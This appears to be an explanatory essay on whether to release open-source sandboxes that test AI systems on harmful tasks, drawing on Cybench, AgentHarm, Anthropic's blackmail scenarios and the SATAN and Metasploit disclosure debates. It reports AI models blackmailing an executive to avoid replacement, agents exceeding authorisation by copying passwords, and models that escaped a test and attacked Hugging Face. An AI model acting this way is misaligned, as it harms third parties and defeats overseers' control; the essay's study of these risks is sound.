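# Open-source sandboxes for exploring harmful AI scenarios: the case for and against release

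## What these sandboxes are and how a run works

In AI research, a sandbox is an isolated computer environment where an AI system can act without affecting real systems or people. Researchers build sandboxes partly to watch AI systems attempt harmful acts, such as breaking into a company's network, buying a forged document or blackmailing a manager. AI companies, universities and government institutes use them mostly to learn what a model can do, and what it tends to do, before people rely on it.

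A team that builds one of these sandboxes must decide whether to release it. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University faced that decision with *Cybench*, a set of 40 hacking exercises for AI systems. Some earlier groups had published comparable code, while others had withheld the details of their work. The Stanford team considered both options and chose to publish. It is hard to say whether another team should do the same with a different sandbox or in a later year, partly because a sandbox is made up of several parts.

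### The six parts

The *isolated environment* is where the AI system's actions take effect. It usually consists of containers (sealed compartments that share one computer's operating system) or virtual machines (whole computers simulated in software). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes software for this purpose. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute distinguishes three things to restrict: the tools a model can use, its access to the machine that hosts the sandbox, and its access to the network.

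The *scenario*, or task, is the situation and goal that the AI system receives. It can be as small as a paragraph of instructions and some invented emails, or as large as a network of twenty machines. The *grader* determines whether a run succeeded. It may be a few lines of code that compare two strings, a separate AI model that reads the record of the run, or a person.

The *agent framework* connects a model to tools, plans its steps and keeps its records. A model on its own only produces text. The framework turns that text into commands, making the model an agent that can take a series of actions. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, found that the framework affects the agent's behaviour substantially, even though it contains no model. They paired four frameworks for coding agents with five models, ran each pair 500 times on harmless programming tasks, and counted how often the agent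 went beyond what the user had authorised, for instance by copying live database passwords into a file. The framework accounted for 56% of the variation between pairs, the model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest.

Those figures measure overreach on innocent tasks and may not apply to skill at attack. The Stanford experiments offer more direct but limited evidence. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a more fully featured terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven solved tasks to eight, while GPT-4o dropped from seven to four.

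*Reference solutions and transcripts* record how to complete the tasks. The Stanford team wrote a solution script for every task because many exercises in circulation do not run or cannot be solved, and an automatic check reruns the scripts. A transcript logs what an agent read, wrote and did. A transcript of a successful attack contains a working attack, so for release decisions it belongs with the solutions. The team reported on the Cybench website that it had published its code "along with all the details of our runs".

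The last part is the *model*, which builders often leave out. For example, the company Deriv open-sourced a sandbox it had built to train its staff against attacks on AI systems. According to derivai's *Security through transparency*, users supply their own access key for a commercial model or run a model on their own machine.

A team can publish any of these parts without the others, and teams have separated them in practice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a set of workplace scenarios with its own code for running them. UK AISI's *Agentic Misalignment* runs the same scenarios on Inspect, the institute's framework.

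### One run, from start to score

Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the player must recover a hidden string called the flag. One of them, MOTP, comes from the HKCert competition. The agent must get the flag from a small website whose login requires one-time passwords.

Before the agent does anything, the framework starts two containers on a shared network. One is the agent's workstation, which runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. The other hosts the website. The workstation holds a copy of the website's source code with a dummy flag in place of the real one, so the agent can study the code but has to get the real flag from the running site.

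The model then receives a prompt containing the goal, the address of the site and a list of the files. It replies in a fixed format: a reflection on the last result, a plan, a line of reasoning, a log of earlier actions and findings, and one action, which is either a command to run or an answer to submit. The framework runs the command on the workstation and returns the output. Zhang and colleagues write each round *t* of this loop as three operations:

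rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)

sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

Here *m* is the agent's memory, *r* the model's whole reply, *a* the action inside it, *s* the state of the sandbox and *o* the output that comes back. In the Stanford set-up, the memory holds only the opening prompt and the last three replies and outputs, so the agent loses anything it found out earlier unless the model carried it forward in its log.

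The loop runs for at most 15 rounds. The grader records a 1 if the agent submits the correct string or the flag appears in the output of one of its commands, and a 0 otherwise. This format is attractive because grading requires no judgement, but an agent one step short of the flag scores the same as one that made no progress. The Stanford team therefore also split the tasks into smaller questions, each with up to five rounds and a single answer. MOTP has five of these, and the last asks for the flag. In one run GPT-4o answered four correctly, including the last, but named the wrong file when asked where one of the weaknesses was. That run scores four fifths on the questions and counts as a full success on the guided version of the task.

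### The main kinds

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill. A *cyber range* is a simulated network for practising or testing attack and defence, and an agent inside it must move from machine to machine. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) published eight ranges modelled on company networks. The ranges contain 156 machines, 113 of which are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Some ranges run antivirus software, and some have a defending AI agent that reacts to suspicious activity. The grader looks for marker files, whose location shows whether the attacking agent gained ordinary or full control of a machine.

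The same release includes 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The team planted 36 of them, but 18 are zero-days, meaning they were not publicly known. A scenario built on a live flaw in software that people use is riskier than an invented exercise.

Other ranges are closed. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results from a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, and Liu and colleagues list the corporate range as not open source. Researchers often have to use both open and closed ranges. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) started with a commercial training service that did not let them install their own agents on its machines. To study AI defenders, they moved to MHBench, an open platform that allowed this, and then to undisclosed scenarios from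 a firm that supplies military and government exercises.

Some suites test an agent's willingness to do harm more than its skill. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 plainly malicious requests in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and disinformation, with variations that bring the total to 440 tasks. The agent has tools for actions such as searching the web and sending email, but they are all dummies that return prepared replies and change nothing. In one task, the user wants a forged passport, and the agent has to search for a seller, open a web page and send an email. The grader checks that the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. It uses an AI model only to judge whether the email requests the passport. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart, which helps researchers tell whether an agent is refusing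 or is unable to do the task. The authors acknowledge that dummy tools make the tasks easier and less realistic, so success is a proxy for harm. The dummy tools also give people deciding on release less to worry about, because they do nothing outside the sandbox either.

Workplace scenarios have no malicious user and test whether a model misbehaves without being asked to. In the main experiments of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, in many versions with an innocuous goal such as serving American interests. It learns from the company's emails that an executive who is having an affair plans to replace it later that day. The researchers removed honest alternatives to blackmail, for instance by implying that the rest of the board could not be reached, and then checked whether the model resorted to it. A control version had no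 threat to the model and no conflict over goals. An AI model classified the transcripts with help from simple text matching.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and released the code so that others could replicate and extend the work. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) extended it to research sabotage, help with fraud, data mislabelling and coaching people to disclose confidential information, and they put all their transcripts online. They add that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The blackmail scenarios are very different from a cyber range, because they are mostly prose and contain no exploit and little that a criminal could not easily make up.

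Several groups simulate an audience to study manipulation on a large scale. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fills a mock social media platform with up to 100,000 agents. Some stand in for ordinary users, others run accounts for a propaganda campaign, and a hidden manager directs the campaign accounts. Every run with the campaign has a matching run without it. The paper defines "directional lift" as how much further the simulated public moves towards the campaign's aim when the campaign is present. Across 13 such pairs, a campaign to lower trust in public institutions produced a lift of 0.336 on the simulator's own scale.

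It is unclear what 0.336 would mean for real people. An AI model judges each encounter with a post, and a preset rule converts that judgement into a change of belief. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real persuasion. A propagandist would likewise learn from such a tool only to the extent that the simulated public resembles the real one.

Sandboxes differ in how much they draw on the outside world. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) keeps its agents off live networks but feeds them current content from the social network Bluesky. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024) describes a sandbox built around a real social media platform instead of an imitation.

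Question sets on dangerous biology and chemistry are sandboxes only in a loose sense, since a model answers multiple-choice questions with no environment or agent involved. They are included here because their builders faced the same problem of release. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of expert-written questions that cost more than $200,000 to produce. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and its builders removed sensitive and export-controlled material before publishing. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models that anyone can download scored between 78% and 86% on the biology part, which has 1,273 questions.

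A high score is not a clear measure of danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that differences in scores on the exam's chemistry part do not directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemistry, because the exam does not show whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could apply its knowledge throughout a multi-step task.

### Release, marginal risk and uplift

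In an *open release*, anyone can download the tool, normally under a licence that permits copying and changes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page lists the benchmark's licence as Apache 2.0, and UK AISI offers its version of the workplace scenarios under the similarly permissive MIT licence. In a *gated release*, people apply for the tool and the team gives it to those it approves. A *private* tool stays with the team, which may still publish results. A team can also combine these approaches, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did by publishing 70% of their tasks and keeping 30% private.

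*Marginal risk* is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds a method of risk assessment around this idea. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the steps. An analyst first specifies the threat and identifies the existing risk and defences, then looks for evidence of added harm, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

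*Uplift* is the measured gain in someone's ability to do a task when given a tool. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, describes a study in which novices and more technical users had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag tasks with help from AI chatbots. Large uplift need not mean large marginal risk. A program that turns a beginner into a passable intruder may add almost nothing to the danger if an equally good one is already free.

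### Why a sandbox is not like a model's weights

Much of the argument about openness in AI concerns weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues attribute both the benefits and the risks of such models to a few properties, including that users can customise them freely and that their use is hard to monitor.

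A sandbox is an environment for exercising a model's capabilities, and whoever downloads it must supply the model. Releasing model weights, by contrast, gives people the capabilities themselves. If the user chooses a commercial model, its developer can keep logs and train it to refuse. In the cyber ranges of Liu and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue in 12 trials. If the user runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there may be nobody monitoring it. But that model's capabilities were already available, so any risk the sandbox adds comes only from what its framework, scenarios and solutions contribute to them.

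This makes the risk of a published sandbox depend on models that did not exist when the team decided to release it, even if the sandbox itself never changes. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues argued that the weakness of current agents limited the danger, but warned that this might not last. The best model they tested solved 17.5% of the tasks without guidance, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. AI World reported in *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) that by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at the first attempt.

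Publishing a sandbox can make it less useful as a test, which does not happen with model weights. Tasks and answers that are online can get into the training data of later models and inflate their scores, a problem known as contamination. Andriushchenko and colleagues held back part of their set for this reason. Sandboxes are also better suited to partial release. A sandbox without its solutions may still serve most researchers well, whereas a model with half its parameters missing is of little use to anyone. Neither kind of release is reversible. Deleting the original code repository does not remove forks, which are independent copies made by other people.

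## The case for releasing them openly

People who favour publishing sandboxes give several reasons. These rest on different assumptions, so one can be wrong even if the others are right. Most of the reasons predate AI. Security researchers spent decades arguing over whether to publish software flaws and the programs that exploit them, and people who publish AI sandboxes often borrow their conclusions.

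### The arguments and what they assume

If an AI company reports that its model blackmailed a manager in a test, outsiders who cannot run the test cannot tell how much the result depended on the model and how much on the wording of the scenario, the grader or the agent framework. Supporters of release therefore regard results from a test that nobody else can run as weak evidence of danger, especially if the company is also asking for new laws. Anthropic gave replication as a reason for releasing its blackmail scenarios. Private results still have some value, since governments sometimes legislate on secret evidence, for example about espionage. A few independent critics could also check the results under an agreement, so the argument supports giving independent people access more strongly than it supports releasing the test to everyone.

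Publishers of security tools also argue that secrecy mostly hurts defenders. derivai explained why Deriv open-sourced its training sandbox: "Bad actors already have environments for testing. We defenders need ours too." The post gives no evidence that bad actors have such environments. The claim is plausible for governments and organised criminals, who can afford to build mock networks and will practise on real ones without permission.

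An incident in July 2026 illustrates this argument, although it involved models, not sandboxes. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the logs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then worked out what had happened with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. The company remarked that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". The intruder was a group of OpenAI models that had broken out of a test in which their usual refusals were reduced. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) describes the episode as the strongest case yet that "the imbalance of model availability is hurting our ability to secure our software".

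This is one incident, and Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack commands, which no sandbox could have supplied. But a firm with a realistic sandbox could have discovered the refusals in a drill. The incident also supports the general point that restrictions have a downside when they limit defenders but not attackers.

Openness also brings in reviewers. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (2002), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that he could not think of one cryptographic system developed in secret that proved free of flaws once the public saw it. A sandbox has many possible flaws for reviewers to find, such as tasks that nobody can solve, graders that accept wrong answers and gaps in the isolation. The argument assumes that competent people will bother to look, and it can understate the work that outside help creates. HD Moore, who started the free hacking toolkit Metasploit,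 recalled in *Metasploit and Money* (2010) that his core team completely rewrote the first two or three contributions from most newcomers but still gave them the credit. Later contributions needed much less work.

Open release also lowers the cost of testing. In its post, Deriv complains of expensive vendor platforms with rigid licences and says that small businesses and students deserve the same tools as giant corporations. The same reasoning applies to universities and regulators in poorer countries, which may have no budget for private testing and nobody to buy it from. A free sandbox removes only part of the expense, because Deriv's users still have to supply the model, and a large cyber range also needs people who can maintain it.

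Finally, supporters say that a public demonstration gets a response where a private warning does not. For example, Moore spent July 2006 publishing browser flaws, and he described the browser makers' responses to Greenemeier (2006), in *Q&A*. Mozilla responded quickly and tested more of its own code with his project's tools. Opera fixed each problem. Apple never replied but eventually patched the most serious flaw. Microsoft answered at first, then went quiet, and updated him on more than 90 pending issues only after a working exploit for one of them appeared.

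Those were companies with products to repair. Legislators have more options, so a group that publishes a sandbox to influence policy cannot be sure which policy it will get. They may even restrict the people who demonstrate the problem. TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* notes that Germany outlawed "hacking tools" in 2007 and that Japan later made it a crime to create or distribute certain kinds of malware. In the same article, Moore argued that security awareness and innovation had declined in the countries with the harshest rules, though he gave no figures.

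### Kerckhoffs's principle and full disclosure

Deriv's post also calls security through obscurity "a failing strategy". This criticism goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals everything but the key. Modern cryptographers go further and publish their methods.

Schneier supports publication in cryptography but warned against applying Kerckhoffs's principle too broadly. Kerckhoffs asked designers not to depend on secrecy, which does not require them to publish. Schneier argued that publication helps in cryptography because many outside experts can and will examine a new system, and because others on the same side are building similar systems and can learn from its mistakes. He would keep missile guidance algorithms classified because few friendly parties could use them and potential enemies could.

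AI sandboxes seem to meet both of Schneier's conditions. Universities, companies and public institutes all build them and reuse each other's work, as UK AISI did with Anthropic's workplace scenarios. But his test also depends on how much the other side would gain, which varies between sandboxes. Attackers would gain more from a range stocked with working attacks than from a set of invented office emails.

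The dispute over *full disclosure* was about a different kind of secret, a flaw that a researcher finds in someone else's product. The researcher must decide whether to publish it, sometimes with a program that exploits it. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, gives an example from outside computing. A researcher named Blaze published a way to defeat master-key lock systems, and the locksmiths were furious. Locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, but nobody had discussed it in public, so customers had no warning.

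Opponents replied that obscurity provides some protection because it makes an attacker work harder. In a post on the site of CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, one argued that some flaws pose little or no danger to the public until somebody publishes them with an exploit. Even this critic objected to owners who try to suppress a flaw indefinitely.

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire compared the computing slogan "no security through obscurity" with the military one, "loose lips sink ships", and asked when each is right. His model uses rankings of high and low rather than numbers, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). One variable, *L*, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Someone who can probe a program thousands of times and learn from every failure will soon uncover what its maker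 is hiding, whereas someone crossing a minefield gets few attempts. By this reasoning, secrecy about a sandbox would do little to stop a patient attacker with a capable model and unlimited retries. It might do more against someone who would give up after an afternoon.

### SATAN and the alarm of 1995

The best-documented early fight over a free security tool was about SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema first described it in a 1993 paper on how to test a site by breaking into it. They believed that system administrators often knew about only the most trivial attacks. The finished program probed a network from outside for a dozen well-known weaknesses, reported those it found without exploiting them, and included a tutorial on how to fix each one.

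Their release notice, *satan* (Venema, 1995), called the program "a two-edged sword". The authors wrote that intruders already had much more intrusive tools, and that they themselves had such tools too but did not intend to give them to the world at large. They also released SATAN in steps. According to the schedule in a mailing-list post, *Summary*, selected expert sites would get it on February 24, major sites on March 15 and everyone else on April 5, with the documentation going public three weeks before the program. The CERT Coordination Center, an emergency team for internet security at Carnegie Mellon University, used the interval to examine a test version and write an advisory. People who cite SATAN as a precedent for openness are therefore citing a staged release whose authors kept their more intrusive tools private.

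The press was still alarmed despite this caution. *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection on Farmer's website, shows that the Oakland Tribune compared releasing the program to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses" and the Los Angeles Times compared it to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. The New York Times warned that SATAN found vulnerabilities "for which we have no solutions", although the program came with instructions for dealing with them. Gallivan's *InternetWorld Diary* reported fears that a new wave of "wannabe hackers" would break into universities, banks and corporations.

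Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, was alarmed too, and he left the company over the program. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), he said that a vice president and at least two lawyers had given him four options: release it only to the company's customers, turn it into a product, drop it or leave.

No catastrophe followed SATAN's release. Incidents reported to the CERT team rose by 3% in 1995, from 2,341 to 2,412, after rising by about 75% the year before, and this was the first time the growth had slowed. *CERT(sm) Coordination Center Statistics* attributes the slowdown partly to changes in reporting. Other response teams were taking some of the calls, sites were handling repeat incidents themselves, and CERT staff had become better at recognising when several reports described one large incident. In *Security Incidents on the Internet*, Howard (1998) reconstructed the team's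 records case by case and found that incidents fell slightly between 1994 and 1995. He found scanners, the category that includes SATAN, in 2.6% of incidents from 1989 to 1995, though the records of tools were incomplete.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the comparison to automatic rifles in 5,000 letterboxes. They cannot show that SATAN prevented any break-ins, or that it was harmless, since changes in reporting could hide a few hundred extra break-ins. One early user, quoted on the same page as the newspapers, pointed out that a SATAN scan was very conspicuous in the target's logs, which may have made it a poor choice for intruders.

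Farmer himself produced the evidence that fits the optimists' view least well. In late 1996, about twenty months after SATAN's release, he used it and some additional tests to survey around 2,200 systems, most of them prominent websites run by banks, newspapers, federal bodies and similar organizations. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reports that nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites had serious potential vulnerabilities, about twice the rate among randomly chosen systems. Any site with common monitoring software would have noticed the scans, yet he says in *Testing methodology* that he received only three emails about them. He did not present this as a definitive statistical survey, and there was no earlier survey to compare it with. Still, a free scanner with repair instructions had not persuaded most of these sites to secure their systems.

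### Metasploit and coordinated disclosure

Metasploit, which Moore released in October 2003, exploits weaknesses, whereas SATAN only reported them. Moore was a penetration tester, someone who attacks systems with their owners' permission, and his team relied on a disorganised collection of scripts. He has given somewhat different accounts of his motives. His 2010 paper describes a practical problem at work that he solved in his spare time, while Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012) quotes him as saying that Metasploit began as "more of a political thing than anything else", intended to democratise security.

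The first version contained 11 exploits and met with more scorn than fear. Most people who responded thought it was either a terrible idea or badly made. A programmer known as spoonm, who sent one particularly nasty email, became the project's second developer. The collection grew to 156 exploits by October 2006. Rapid7, a security company, bought the project in 2009 and kept it open source. Its *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012) announced the thousandth exploit in December 2012.

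By then Joshua Corman of Akamai Technologies had proposed "HD Moore's Law": "Casual attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit." Pete Lindstrom, an analyst, told TechTarget that individual organisations could use Metasploit to reduce their own risk while increasing everyone's risk overall, because attackers strike before most organisations have time to patch. Moore answered that nearly every recent Metasploit exploit for programs such as browsers and Flash had come from attacks already under way. David Litchfield, a security researcher, said that without such toolkits criminals would write their own and leave "the good guys unarmed".

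Marcus Ranum of Tenable Network Security was once sure that Metasploit increased risk. He later came to think that easier attacks also pressed owners to strengthen their systems, and that nobody knew enough about how these effects overlapped to say which was larger. That fairly describes the state of the argument after nearly ten years. More than a million unique downloaders had used Metasploit's update server in a single year.

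The two sides found a working compromise in *coordinated disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The prospect of publication discourages the maker from doing nothing in the meantime. Moore told Greenemeier that he usually waited for a patch but made exceptions for slow vendors. Metasploit let each contributor decide when to release. In August 2012, for example, an exploit for a flaw in Java entered the toolkit before Oracle had released a fix.

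Publishing attack code may lead to harm even when a patch is available. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm hit 75,000 systems through a flaw that already had a patch. The worm was based largely on demonstration code that David Litchfield had presented at the Black Hat security conference. He told TechTarget that the experience "shook my academic bubble". He still thought research was necessary, but now believed that researchers had to consider the consequences of what they published.

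Coordinated disclosure works for some AI sandboxes. If a sandbox contains an unknown flaw in real software, its builders can notify the software's maker and wait for a patch. If a scenario shows that a particular model blackmails people, they can notify the model's developer. But coordinated disclosure doesn't work for a sandbox that only makes it easier to build a better attacking agent, because there is nobody to notify and no patch to wait for.

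### Novices and repairs

The claim that attackers already have such tools may be true of capable attackers, such as an intelligence service, but not of a bored teenager. For example, every flaw that the program SATAN looked for was already public, but The Independent observed in 1995 that the information was hard to find and collate, and that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to look. SATAN put that information in one place for anyone to use.

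Moore found that most public exploit code was useless to professionals because it lacked basic information and worked only under narrow conditions. His team rewrote all 19 exploits in the second version from scratch and greatly improved most of them. This was valuable to penetration testers, but it also means the earlier code was not equivalent to what he released. The audience also changed. The developers first intended the tool for people who knew what they were doing, but by 2006, 90% of users were running the Windows version of a program written for Unix, and the team was building a graphical interface. If someone publishes a sandbox for experts, other people will probably make it easier to use.

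Defenders of release can reply that a novice with Metasploit still needed some skill to find a vulnerable target and choose the right attack, as eWeek's *Open-Source Tool Roots Out More Exploits* pointed out. Mike Rothman, a security analyst, accepted that the toolkit had helped "a lot of bad people" but saw an advantage in having a public minimum standard for security, since any company could check whether it would survive an attack that anyone could launch. Supporters of open AI sandboxes can add that a novice in 2026 would find it easier to ask a capable model directly. This argument works for scenarios and graders, but it is weaker for a polished agent framework or a set of successful transcripts, because these could make the same model more effective for an unskilled user.

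The other weak point is that publishing a flaw helps defenders only if somebody can fix it, and the software debate was about flaws that could be patched. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that openness has favoured defence in traditional software, but doubt that this will carry over to highly capable AI models. They argue that safety flaws in models take a lot of time and money to study, and that the fixes are often neither simple nor easy to apply. A developer also cannot make people who have downloaded a model install the improved version.

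Their argument is about releasing models, so how strongly it counts against releasing sandboxes depends on where the flaw lies. If a published scenario exposes bad behaviour in a commercial model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer can change the model for all users at once, which no software maker could do in response to Slammer. If the model is open-weight, old copies remain in circulation. If the weakness is in people, for instance if a certain style of message deceives most readers, there may be no way to fix it.

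Supporters reply that secrecy does not fix anything either, and that people can act on a warning even if they cannot remove its cause. A customer who knows that a lock is weak can buy another one. A hospital that has watched an agent misbehave in a sandbox can refuse to give it access to patient records. Developers sometimes respond too. Anthropic, for example, has made progress on its blackmail tests. But the company found the problem itself before publishing, and might have made the same progress had it kept the scenarios private.

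## The case for holding them back

People can argue for holding a sandbox back and still accept that it would help defenders. Their argument starts from the fact that a team can release a sandbox later if withholding it was a mistake, but can't undo a release. Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from debates over viruses and nuclear weapons, where a mistaken release could do far more harm than anything in the history of SATAN or Metasploit.

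### A mistake that nobody can undo

A team can't recall the copies of a sandbox once it has published it, so withholding is the only choice it can later reverse. Seger and colleagues make this point about AI models, and add that users who want to cause harm have a reason to refuse later safety improvements. If the developers of a sandbox removed a working attack from the repository, people who wanted the attack would probably keep the old version while honest users updated.

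This argument supports delaying release more than permanent secrecy. Seger and colleagues expect some models to be too risky to release at first but think they may become safe later, as society grows more resilient. For a sandbox built on flaws in real software, the delay might last only until most users have installed the patches.

Other sandboxes become more dangerous over time, as the tools for using them improve. The genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus are public, and Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, worried about what this would mean as machines for building DNA improved and spread. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, advise scientists to consider foreseeable hazards as well as present ones.

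Sandboxes relate to AI models in much the same way. Cybench scores rose steeply after 2024. That does not show that the release helped anyone carry out an attack, but the benchmark's developers had no way to test in advance what effect releasing it would have two years later.

A mistaken release would also harm people who had no say in it. The research team gets the citations, but the victims of a resulting fraud may never have heard of the project. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) argues that people should have a timely say in decisions that will affect them. Esvelt, a biologist, was writing about gene drives, which spread engineered genes through wild populations, and concluded that researchers in that field should disclose their plans earlier. The argument from consent therefore supports consulting the public before building a dangerous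 sandbox, but gives much less support to building one in secret and then withholding it.

### What a sandbox spares a novice

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) expect publication to most help attackers with enough skill to apply the knowledge but too little to discover it. They call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Attackers above it can already do what a published tool would let them do, and those below it could not use the tool. The zone's position depends on what a team publishes. Code matters most to less capable readers, while a strong insight matters most to capable ones, who can write the code themselves once they have the idea.

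Much of the hard work in building a sandbox is getting a model, a framework, some tools and a target to run together. A novice who downloads a tested benchmark such as Cybench starts with parts that already work.

The grader may be even more useful to an attacker. Someone who practises intrusion or fraud on real victims gets unclear results and risks arrest with every attempt. In a sandbox, they can try as many times as they like and see immediately whether each attempt worked. A developer could also use those results to train a model to attack.

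Shevlane and Dafoe describe a related problem with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. Its makers also built a detector for such articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Anyone with the detector can do the same, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a reason not to release it.

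How much this matters depends on what else a novice lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which a piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. For an attack on a company, that piece may be a sufficiently skilled model, which the sandbox does not contain. A model that can carry out a complicated attack may also be able to write its own framework, in which case the download saves the novice only an afternoon of work. The argument for holding sandboxes back is therefore strongest while models can use a well-built framework but cannot yet build one. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to think about this but no measurements, so their work does not show how much effort a download would save.

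### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He lists many types, and six of them apply to sandboxes.

| Type | Meaning | Example in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data create a risk, as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen does | A working exploit in a solution script or transcript |
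| Idea hazard | A general idea creates a risk even without the details | The news that a certain kind of attack by AI agents is possible |
| Attention hazard | Drawing attention to known ideas or data raises the risk | A catalogue of harmful scenarios with the success rate for each |
| Template hazard | People copy an example, such as a way of organising work | A simulated propaganda campaign with a hidden manager directing the accounts |
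| Enemy hazard | An enemy becomes stronger by obtaining information | A hostile state practising on a realistic copy of a company network |
| Development hazard | Progress in a field produces harmful capabilities, whoever the rivals are | Better frameworks and tests that speed up work on attacking agents in general |

Bostrom thinks attention hazards are especially easy to overlook. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and a warning can shorten that search. Lewis and colleagues give two examples from biological weapons. When Western powers renounced such weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that they were useful and developed its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme.

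A suite of harmful scenarios could shorten a criminal's search for a workable scheme more than a speech or a treaty could, because it usually comes with models' success rates for each scenario. Many scenarios add little, though, since criminals already know about blackmail and forged passports. Schemes that became practical only with AI agents are more concerning, because fewer people have thought of them.

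Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom observes that censored books often find more readers, and that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that a public dispute over whether to release something advertises it. A team that intends to hold a sandbox back would therefore do best to decide early and say little, although a team hiding something embarrassing would behave the same way.

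Anyone who opposes publishing a sandbox because it is an information hazard still has to argue that the risk is large enough to justify losing the benefits of release. Bostrom set out to catalogue the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits, and he says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist.

### Disclosure that favours defenders

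Lewis and colleagues suggest *differential disclosure*, which means disclosing information in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage compared with good ones, rather than simply choosing between openness and secrecy. Sometimes this means publishing in full. If the only plausible attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably know the material already, and publication lets defenders catch up. But if attackers are numerous and unskilled, even a fact that any expert could rediscover may be worth withholding.

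Shevlane and Dafoe supply most of the questions a team would need to ask. Would attackers have got the knowledge anyway, and could they apply it? Would defenders have got it anyway? How many more people would work on a solution after publication, does a good solution exist, and how hard would it be to spread? For software flaws, the answers favor publication because patches are usually quick to write and easy to spread.

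Shevlane and Dafoe's contrasting example is a fraud in which criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. No software patch can change the fact that people recognise each other by voice. A detector might help, but it could require surveillance of ordinary calls and would raise false alarms. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. By their standards, a cyber range built on patched flaws is a better candidate for release than a simulator that shows which messages deceive people.

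A team can misjudge whether a disclosure would help attackers or defenders more. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because nobody had developed an antitoxin for the new type. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence also limited how many groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories received samples of the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it looked. A team that withholds a sandbox because agents do alarmingly well in it runs the same risk, since a faulty grader could be inflating the results.

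Lewis and colleagues still regard uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. That argument is convincing for a virus that could start a pandemic. For most sandboxes published so far, the difference in harm is probably much smaller, so the argument for caution is weaker.

### The unilateralist's curse

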